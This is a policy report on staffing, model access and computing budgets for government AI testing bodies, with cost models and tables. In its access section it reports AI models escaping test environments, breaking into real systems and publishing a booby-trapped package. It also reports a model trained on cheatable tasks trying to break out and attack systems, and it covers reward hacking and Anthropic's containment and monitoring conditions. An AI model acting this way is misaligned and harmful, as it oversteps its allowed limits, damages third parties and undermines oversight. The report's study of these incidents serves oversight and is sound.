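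Competition for the same people is growing. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting outside evaluation firms as a way to check their companies' safety practices. Those firms will need staff. Governments also depend on nonprofits to do contract work. SecureBio has worked for both CAISI and the AI Office, so if AISI hired several of SecureBio's virologists, it could delay tests that the AI Office has already paid for.

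Government hiring still adds people to public testing when it recruits from AI companies. Irving came to AISI from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became the prime minister's AI adviser, had worked at OpenAI. The AI Office's Simon Möller came from Google. If 40 people join a public body in a year and 10 of them come from nonprofit evaluators or other governments, public testing gains 30 people. The other 10 may also become more productive, because a government can give them access to classified information or to models that a nonprofit can't get.

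Training is a slower remedy because it takes years to produce experienced testers. The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a foundation to support NIST with private money, and IFP suggests using it for fellowships that bring new people into the field. A legislator who wants more testing capacity in 2030 could reasonably put part of a funding increase into training now, instead of having public bodies bid against each other for the same few hundred people.

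### Yearly hiring rates

Past growth is the best guide to how fast each body could expand. These are estimates for technical staff, on the assumption that the posts have funding:

| Body | Evidence | Defensible rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 90 technical staff by August 2025, then over 100 by July 2026 | 25 to 40 net |
| CAISI | Budget for about 33 staff three years after it was set up | 10 to 20 net |
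| AI Office | 27 technology specialists hired in 2024; about 40 posts of all kinds planned for 2027 | 15 to 25 before departures |

The top of AISI's range comes from its early growth. AISI added about 50 technical staff a year after it opened in November 2023, but that includes some it inherited from the Frontier AI Taskforce. Counting from June 2023, when the taskforce was getting started, the rate is about 40 a year. The lower figure of 25 allows for a larger organisation losing more people each year. If 15% of AISI's 100 technical staff leave in a year, it has to hire 40 people to grow by 25.

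CAISI's hiring rate is the least certain because it rests on a headcount estimated from the budget. Thirty-three people in three years, including support staff, is 11 a year. The fiscal 2027 request, which is $27m according to IFP and $28m according to NIST's slides, could support roughly 60 people at either figure. CAISI would need about two and a half years to reach that size at 11 a year, and less than a year and a half at 20 a year. The higher rate would be believable if CAISI had a permanent director and quickly used the special pay routes.

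The AI Office's rate covers technology specialists only. Counting all staff, the office grew at a rate of about 25 people a year between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The 2027 call would add people faster than that if the Commission filled all 40 posts, but its record gives little reason to expect it to.

New staff also take time to become useful. If AISI hires 40 people at an even pace through the year, they will do about 20 person-years of work that year, even if each is fully productive from the first day. Recruitment takes up existing testers' time. If AISI assesses eight serious candidates for each post, and each candidate takes ten hours of technical staff time, including marking the tests, filling 40 posts would take 3,200 hours. That is about two person-years, as much staff time as a deep round.

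## Checking whether access to models is the limit

Access to models is the limit if funded testers have no model to work on, or get one too late or in too restricted a version to answer their questions. A legislator could ask each of the three bodies how many unreleased models it requested in the past year, how many it received, which versions it got and how many days it had with each. None appears to publish these figures, so the evidence comes from agreements, laws and a few cases in which access changed suddenly.

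### What each level of access reveals

Commercial models usually have two layers of protection. Classifiers, which are separate programs, block forbidden requests and replies. Safety training makes the model itself refuse some requests. A developer can give testers a version with safety training but no classifiers, or a "helpful-only" version with neither.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models ran without classifiers but still had their safety training, so if one had refused a task, that would not have shown it lacked the skill.

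| Access | What a tester can find out | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How well the safeguards hold | What the model could do without them |
| Classifiers off | More of what the model can do | Skills that its safety training makes it withhold |
| Helpful-only version | Something close to its full ability | Why it behaves as it does |
| The model's reasoning | Whether it suspects a test or knowingly breaks a rule | Anything it does not write down |
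| Weights (the numbers that store what it learned) | What happens inside it as it works | How training produced that |
| Training records and internal systems | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the company's own tests would catch it | Whatever the company withholds |

One of the three incidents shows why testers need to see a model's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public website. Its written reasoning included the point that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, followed by the wrong conclusion that the network was simulated. A tester who saw only the actions might have judged the model more reckless, or less aware of its surroundings, than it was.

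Training records can reveal problems that a test of the finished model might miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic had also flagged more than 10% of the practice tasks in its normal training as faulty, including some that were broken and some that rewarded cheating. An outsider without the training records would not know which tasks a model had learned from.

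Deeper access is worth paying for only when the evaluation requires it. The public product is enough to test whether a safeguard works, and a biology team may need a helpful-only version of the model but not its source code. Training records also take a lot of staff time to read.

### How long testers get

Testers usually have only days or a few weeks with a model before release, as METR described. In May 2026, a draft US executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with the most capable models before release, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

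The number of people a tester needs rises steeply as the window shrinks:

people = W / (D − s)

Here W is the testing work in person-days, D is the length of the window in days, and s is the time for setting up and reporting, which extra staff can't shorten much. The deep round priced earlier takes 24 staff months, of which 19 are left after access, planning and reporting. At 30 days to the month, that is 570 person-days. If s is 10 days, an assumption for illustration, the results are:

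| Window | Days left for testing | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 80 | 7 |
| 30 days | 20 | 29 |
| 14 days | 4 | 143 |

No testing body could hire 143 testers for four days. A tester with 14 days would drop parts of the testing round instead. An eight-week laboratory trial wouldn't fit into either window, and more money wouldn't shorten it because the cells would grow no faster.

Money does help before the window opens. A body can reduce W and s by building its tests, preparing a secure computing environment and lining up specialists. Money can't buy a larger D, because only the developer or a law can provide more days. Advance notice helps too, and may become more common. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers consider whether their release timetables should allow for the government's 30 days.

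### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests after release as well as before it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, so CAISI can finish work it doesn't have time for before release. But users may already have the model when CAISI finds a flaw.

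Meta is not among the five. In May 2026, when Christoph wrote about the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, Meta was also the most prominent large developer that had not signed it.

The clearest evidence of access in Britain concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Westminster Brief reported that Kanishka Narayan, then a minister at DSIT, said in March 2026 that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that developers such as these two had fixed before release. To do this, AISI needs a working version of the model some time before launch, but Narayan did not say how long it usually gets.

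A developer can legally decline to share a model in either country, and Trump's order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The public body can still test the product after release, or download the model if its weights are open, but it loses access to the version without safeguards and the chance to get flaws fixed before the public has the model. Developers have some reason to cooperate because they get free testing by people with access to classified information.

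A government can also end access that a developer is willing to give. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models (The Independent, *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban*, 2026). Security researchers and company leaders asked it to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that the precedent would stop American models from doing defensive security research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). It is unclear whether the order affected AISI, but the leading developers AISI relies on are mostly American, so a US order could leave its staff with much less to test, whatever its budget.

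### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gives the main role in testing advanced models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the US signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rather than to CAISI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

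The first was a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA, White House officials and others. The second was a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The government may therefore have the model for more than 30 days before the public does.

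The three lead bodies have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, on the design of both. The May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultation, according to BGR's comparison. CAISI itself has no named role.

The order covers only hacking, so CAISI's agreements remain the main route for testing chemical and biological risks. For cyber testing, a developer could now satisfy the government by dealing only with the NSA, which might leave a larger CAISI cyber team with fewer models than it could test. A legislator considering the $28m budget request for fiscal 2027 should ask whether CAISI will get covered models at the same time as the NSA, and on what terms. The order provides no money, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever Congress appropriates.

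### European Union

The AI Office can legally require access to models. Since 2 August 2026, as Christoph describes, it has had three powers. First, it can require a provider of general-purpose models to supply documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can then evaluate the model directly, using its programming interface (API) or source code. Finally, if it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require changes or, in the extreme case, have the model withdrawn from the market.

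Sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing access. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, gives a single maximum for fines, €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and lists refusing access among the grounds for a fine. Christoph puts the maximum for refusals at €7.5m or 1%. The difference hardly matters for the largest developers. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9bn, so 1% would exceed €3bn, far more than it would cost Google to let the Office test a model.

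Access to some models is limited for now, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This gap will shrink quickly, because developers replace their leading models several times a year.

The Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The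 other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about an AI system built on a model need not answer, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the same rule covers the models themselves, the Office did not yet use its full power to compel answers in the first letters.

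In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. These subjects match the safety requests in August, so she was probably describing the same letters. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, said that the companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Office had found the documents those two had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two companies' hacking incidents. The Commission was still reviewing companies' replies on 11 October, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out that a request does not imply a breach.

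The Office does not appear to have ordered an evaluation of any model as of early December 2026. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and moves to formal powers if those fail. This order makes sense for a regulator that may have to defend a fine in court, but it takes months, so a test under these powers is more likely to come after a model's release than before it.

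In the spring of 2026, the EU still had no power to demand a model. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic chose the model and the recipient, and could have offered nothing. The offer was useful, but ENISA does not enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since August, the AI Office has been able to choose the model itself. Its safety unit has about 40 people, so the office is now more likely to run short of staff than of legal access.

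### The halt to cyber testing in July 2026

Access can also disappear for a few weeks without anyone refusing it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified the three incidents, which involved six runs in the test environment of Irregular, a security company it works with. Neither company knew that the environment had an open internet connection.

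Anthropic briefly stopped its own tests of unreleased models while it added monitoring and stronger isolation. Outside organisations' cyber tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", according to Reuters. Anthropic announced on 31 August that these outside tests had resumed. If they stopped on 23 July, the halt lasted at most 39 days.

The halt affected Irregular and any other organisation due to test an unreleased Claude model's hacking skills. Anthropic did not publish a list of those organisations. AISI tests Anthropic's models for hacking skills, so the halt would have covered it if it had a test of an unreleased model planned. The halt did not apply to biology tests, or to tests of released models or other developers' models.

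The loss depends on what the testers did during the halt. If AISI had 20 cyber testers at £150,000 to £200,000 a year each, 39 days of their time would cost about £320,000 to £430,000. They could have spent that time building tests or examining other developers' models, which would make the real loss smaller. If Anthropic shared three new models a year at even intervals, a 39-day halt would prevent about a third of one cyber test on average. But releases don't come at even intervals, and for a model due out in August, the halt could have prevented the whole test, which extra money would not have restored.

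The tests resumed on stricter terms. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- run tests in an isolated environment, by default without internet access, and check the isolation each time
- have the model try to escape from that environment, under close supervision, before testing begins
- confirm that each task is solvable, because agents look for other routes when a target is offline
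- state in the prompt which systems are off limits
- monitor the model's reasoning and actions as they happen, and stop any run that goes out of bounds

A public body can hire engineers to meet these conditions, so part of the access problem is a spending problem. The conditions also apply to skilled testers. AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

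### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger assessment by outsiders working inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. If both companies kept these promises fully, testers could study models throughout training, and the short window for testing before release would matter much less.

Anthropic has gone further with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.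 Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

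Critics say that this falls short of Altman's September pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the planned work but concluded that the terms don't meet the pledge. The published terms do fall short of it, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still widen access.

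Neither company has named a government body among its embedded evaluators. The pledges therefore give little direct help to AISI, CAISI or the AI Office, unless these bodies obtain similar terms or pay a nonprofit that has them.

If evaluators did obtain this access, staff would immediately become the limit. Apollo's six people for four months come to 24 staff months, as much as the whole deep round, for one set of questions about one company. If CAISI placed six people at each of the five developers it has agreements with, it would need 30, almost all of the 33 or so that its budget would support. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would cost $10.5m, more than Congress's $10m ceiling for the year.

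Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team that size can't audit a leading AI company, because it would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, so his claim calls for some caution, but the same difficulty arises with transcripts, which already cost far more to read than the tests cost to run.

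### Whether competence earns access

Advocates of larger budgets can argue that spending on good staff and strong security would buy access indirectly, because developers lend unreleased models to testers who keep secrets and find flaws worth fixing.

Several relationships fit this pattern. Anthropic wrote that work by the technical teams at CAISI and AISI had "materially improved the security of our systems". METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before six of its staff began working inside the company, and Apollo had already done joint research with OpenAI. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review. But praising testers also advertises a company's own caution, and the company may have widened access for other reasons.

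Political pressure is one obvious way to get access to models. The pledges came after the summer's hacking incidents, and OpenAI linked its programme to the commitments it had made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The EU gained the right to test models by passing a law, years before its safety unit had many staff.

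CAISI is the strongest counterexample, because its competence helped it with developers but did not protect its role within government. Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June that the centre's experts were a trusted resource for leading developers. He wrote because the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its findings and had just given the lead on cyber testing to other agencies.

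Another problem with paying for access in this way is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so a body that depends on their goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A tester that publishes unwelcome findings may be more useful to the public but less likely to get early access to the next model.

The argument is most convincing for security, because Anthropic has set conditions that a tester must meet before it can run cyber tests. Meeting them need not be expensive. Three engineers at AISI's assumed staff costs would cost £450,000 to £600,000 a year, no more than 1% of its planned £60m. Before funding anything larger, a finance ministry could ask the evaluation body which developers have refused it access, and whether any of them cited weak security or a lack of expertise.

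## Checking whether computing power is the limit

A testing body needs two kinds of computing power, and money spent on one does little for the other. To test a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it sends prompts to the developer's servers and usually pays by the token. To test an open-weight model, study a safeguard closely or train small models for research, it needs processors it controls. A national supercomputer can't run GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI keeps the weights, and credit with OpenAI doesn't buy time on a supercomputer.

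Computing power is the limit if testers have time to do the runs and read the results but cancel or shorten runs for lack of it. A low token limit doesn't prove a shortage. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of hacking tests, a fortieth of its limit for an attempt at "The Last Ones". According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set. AISI uses these tests to estimate how long a task a model can complete, and without the limit the models would succeed too often for the estimate to be reliable. To make the tests more useful, AISI needs harder tasks, which people have to write, rather than more tokens.

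### How fast testing bills grow

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They used three benchmarks, covering advanced science questions, competition mathematics and software tasks, and combined token counts from Epoch AI with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

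Over the same period, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Both trends are possible because the newest models use far more tokens. If the price of running a model falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the bill for the best score rises tenfold.

Checking whether cheap models have reached last year's danger level gets cheaper every year. But testing before release is usually meant to find out the most that the newest model can do, and that is getting more expensive.

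The range of 3 to 18 has weaknesses as a forecast because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and some of the growth started from a tiny base. Among the models that offered the best value on the science questions, the median cost of a full run was 8 cents. A rise from cents to dollars is weak evidence of how costs will grow for a round that already uses $100,000 of tokens. Across all models, the average cost of the software benchmark stayed roughly flat. However, Gundlach and colleagues left out newer tests of agents and long documents, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive. It is reasonable to plan for costs to triple each year, and the 18-fold rate is better used to test whether a budget could cover an unexpectedly fast rise.

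Testers can also control some of their costs by setting the token limit. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how a limit saves money but can hide what a model can do. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. In the official run, each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours.

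That rule caps the cost of testing at $20,400 per model. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other leading models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget, so testing each of those four cost about as much as testing GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups. These were less systematic, and Epoch AI doesn't count them towards the model's score. They brought the total to five problems solved and over $220,000 spent. Each solution to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the official $300 limit would have cut all of them off.

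The extra $200,000 or so works out at about $67,000 for each additional problem solved. Most of it probably went on problems that the model never solved. A public body looking for a rare but dangerous ability would also have to pay for failed attempts, because it can't tell in advance which ones will succeed. The extra attempts showed Epoch AI that the model could solve 7% of the problems at least once, compared with its official score of 3%.

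### The bill for 10, 30 and 100 models

The tokens in the deep round priced earlier cost $96,500, or about $100,000. This is a fair starting point because it lies between the $20,000 and $220,000 that Epoch AI spent. The table assumes that every model gets a deep round and that the bill per model triples each year. It compares the bill with AISI's £60m a year ($80m), CAISI's $15m, and the AI Office's roughly €3m a year for testing contracts (about $3.5m at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro).

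| Models a year | Computing bill | Share of AISI's budget | Share of CAISI's budget | Share of AI Office testing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, now | $1m | 1% | 7% | 29% |
| 30, now | $3m | 4% | 20% | 86% |
| 100, now | $10m | 12% | 67% | 290% |
| 10, in two years | $9m | 11% | 60% | 260% |
| 30, in two years | $27m | 34% | 180% | 780% |
| 100, in two years | $90m | 112% | 600% | 2,600% |

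The later rows assume that budgets stay the same. If AISI's new money raised its budget to £100m a year, 30 models would take 20% of it in two years. If CAISI got the $28m it requested, ten models would take 32%. Starting from Epoch AI's official run would divide the table's figures by five, and starting from all its attempts would slightly more than double them.

If the bill grew 18-fold each year, it would be 324 times larger after two years, and evaluating ten models would cost $324m, four times AISI's annual budget. No public body would pay that, so evaluators would run fewer attempts or set lower limits.

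At present, staff would run out well before computing power. Thirty deep rounds take 60 person-years, nearly twice CAISI's estimated headcount. One hundred deep rounds take 200 person-years, about twice AISI's technical staff. A body that tested 100 models could therefore give most of them only a quick check, using about $5,000 of tokens each.

Staff for a deep round cost about $700,000 at US rates. If token bills triple every year and staff time stays the same, tokens will cost more than staff after about 21 months, or after eight months at the 18-fold rate. Staff time would probably rise too, because longer runs produce longer transcripts, so it would take longer for tokens to overtake staff. A finance ministry setting a budget to 2030 could let the testing body move money between pay and computing without asking permission each time.

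### Who supplies the computing power

In 2023 the UK government promised AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to Isambard-AI and Dawn, two new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guaranteed AISI a dedicated share of public computing power, which AISI divides among its own projects. The government's reason was that AISI has to "operate independently, flexibly, and at scale".

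The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as priority access to more than £1.5bn of computing. That figure is the price of whole facilities, which AISI shares with universities and companies. If AISI used 2% of that value over five years, it would receive computing worth £6m a year, equal to a tenth of its budget, and the sum would not appear in its accounts.

Priority access is valuable because Britain's public research systems are routinely oversubscribed, according to the roadmap. In July 2025, most of them were due to reach the end of their working lives within 18 months. The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource, the network that includes Isambard-AI and Dawn, twentyfold by 2030. If AISI's needs tripled every year from 2025, they would grow 243-fold by 2030, so it would need a much larger share of the network. Rented capacity could cover some of the gap. A notice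 on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, describes a cloud computing contract for the network worth up to £250m over up to four years.

UK AISI promises recruits "ample compute". Recruitment adverts are weak evidence, but researchers would soon find out if the promise were false. AISI also has the supercomputers for open models, and tokens for 30 deep rounds come to about 4% of its budget, so it is probably not short of computing power now.

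CAISI depends more on others. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, NIST published a notice to find companies that could host and run open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. The notice is market research and doesn't commit NIST to buying anything, but it suggests that CAISI either lacks enough processors or would rather rent them. CAISI also helps with tests on USAi, a cloud platform run by the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency (MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*). Agencies use USAi to choose chat and coding tools, so it is unlikely to suit tests of weapons knowledge.

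In the Institute for Progress's cost model, about $1m of CAISI's $15m goes to computing. That would pay for the tokens in ten deep rounds and leave nothing for processors. The institute estimates that CAISI's monitoring and evaluation work would cost $13.7m, and that everything the administration has asked of the centre would cost up to $84m, including computing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a still larger version with its own high-security computing facilities. It would cost $155m to $275m to set up and $67m to $155m a year to run. The setup cost is 10 to 18 times CAISI's current budget. Such facilities make sense if developers hand over the weights of their best models, or if many tests must stay classified. They would add little to testing done through developers' servers, so a legislator could ask which kind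 of testing the money is for.

Europe's public supercomputers belong mainly to EuroHPC, a partnership of European countries that includes Britain. They serve researchers and companies, and the AI Office does not appear to have published how much time, if any, it gets on them for testing. Its clearest source of computing is the cloud support lot of its testing tender. If the tender were split equally among its lots, this one would pay for the tokens in just under six deep rounds a year. The Office could therefore run short of computing sooner than AISI if it began using its new powers on many models, unless the providers paid to run them.

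### When developers pay with credits

Developers can also give testers free use of their models. The clearest British example is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI. HM Treasury gave it £100m in cash and announced up to £200m in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the credits are provided in full, they will make up two thirds of the lab's resources. The two amounts are easy to add together or confuse. The summary of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* says that £200m "will be invested" in the lab, although the article gives the cash as £100m.

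Credits replace cash only up to the amount the recipient would have spent on that company's models anyway:

cash saved = min(credits, planned spending on that company's models)

If the lab had planned to spend £10m on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, credits of £200m would save it £10m. The rest would pay for experiments it would not have bought, which may still be useful. A body like AISI would save much less. At today's prices, 30 deep rounds a year use $3m of tokens, so £200m would last almost 90 years even if every model came from those two companies. Extra credit would soon save a testing body nothing, so credits on that scale would better suit a laboratory that uses AI all day for its own research.

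Processors can also be donated. In October 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, promised British safety research $250m of computing over five years. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* mentions AISI, but in its own announcement NVIDIA named three academic groups as recipients and said most of the computing would go to the wider research community. AISI may get some of it, but should not budget for it. The terms were still open in October. Some of the research will use NVIDIA's own security software, so the donor can influence which tools researchers study without asking for any particular result.

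The main objection to credits is that they make testers dependent on the companies they test. A company could reduce its gift after an unwelcome report, and a tester who expects this might soften the report. Even a fair tester can lose trust. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have acted as Epoch AI's client when it funded an earlier mathematics benchmark. The comment was partly guesswork, but a reader who shares the suspicion has a reason to discount Epoch AI's later finding that only OpenAI's model solved any Erdős problems. Epoch AI can answer that doubt well because it published its code and a computer checks the proofs. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a finding that a model gives dangerous biology advice.

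Free tokens can distort a comparison even if the donor applies no pressure. If a tester gives the donor's model 30 attempts at a task because they are free, but gives a rival's model only ten because it must pay for them, the donor's model has more chances to succeed and may look more dangerous than it is.

One reply is that public testers already depend on developers for access to models, which money can't guarantee. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that nobody who relies on someone else's technology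 can be sure an arrangement will last.

This reply shows that refusing credits would not make a tester independent, but credits could still do harm. A company can cut them off quietly, while refusing a government access to a model would probably make the news.

Better terms would remove much of the remaining risk. A company could commit credits several years in advance and give up the right to withdraw them. A ministry could hold and distribute the credits, so that the company and the testers don't discuss money with each other. The most independent option is for the testing body to pay the normal price for the runs behind any published finding about a donor, and use credits only for building tests and research. AISI could afford that, since the tokens for 30 deep rounds cost about 4% of its budget. The same policy would take about 20% of CAISI's budget, so small testing bodies benefit most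 from credits and would find it hardest to do without them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory "independent of commercial interests". Such a laboratory would need a computing budget large enough to pay for its own tests, or it would also have to decide whether to rely on company credits.

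## Recognising when more testing adds little

A testing body can have the staff, models and computing power for another round and still learn little from it, or learn something that nobody acts on. A rough way to value a round is:

value = p × q × B

A round of testing is worth funding only if p × q × B is at least its cost, where p is the chance that the result changes what people already believed, q is the chance that somebody then acts on it, and B is the benefit of that action. If a deep round costs $1m, p is 10% and q is 20%, B must be at least $50m. Preventing one serious attack on a hospital network might be worth that much. But for a model that barely differs from its predecessor, p could be so close to zero that no plausible benefit would justify a full round.

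### Tests that models have outgrown

The nonprofit METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to do it. METR gives the model six attempts at each task, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. When a model passes nearly every task, that point depends on the few longest tasks, or lies beyond all of them.

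In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more. On 8 May, 14 weeks after the expansion, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

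Running the model more often would not solve this. Sixty attempts at each of the five longest tasks would measure performance on those five very precisely, but would still cover only five tasks. How long the tasks take humans is also uncertain. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimated that correcting for this could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of zero to 60%.

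Money can pay for longer tasks and better measurements of how long people take to do them. If three experts attempt each task at $100 an hour, 50 tasks of 16 hours cost $240,000 in pay. Tasks of 160 hours would cost $2.4m, and each attempt would take an expert four working weeks. A body the size of AISI could afford that, but finding enough experts with a free month would be hard.

METR also lacks the capacity to measure every model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as missing. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory be done in a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check whether the model passed by cheating. Extra staff would fill these gaps, but for any model with a time horizon above 16 hours, they would only add another result that METR considers unreliable.

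AISI's hacking tests have the same problem. After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April 2026, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

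The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
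|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

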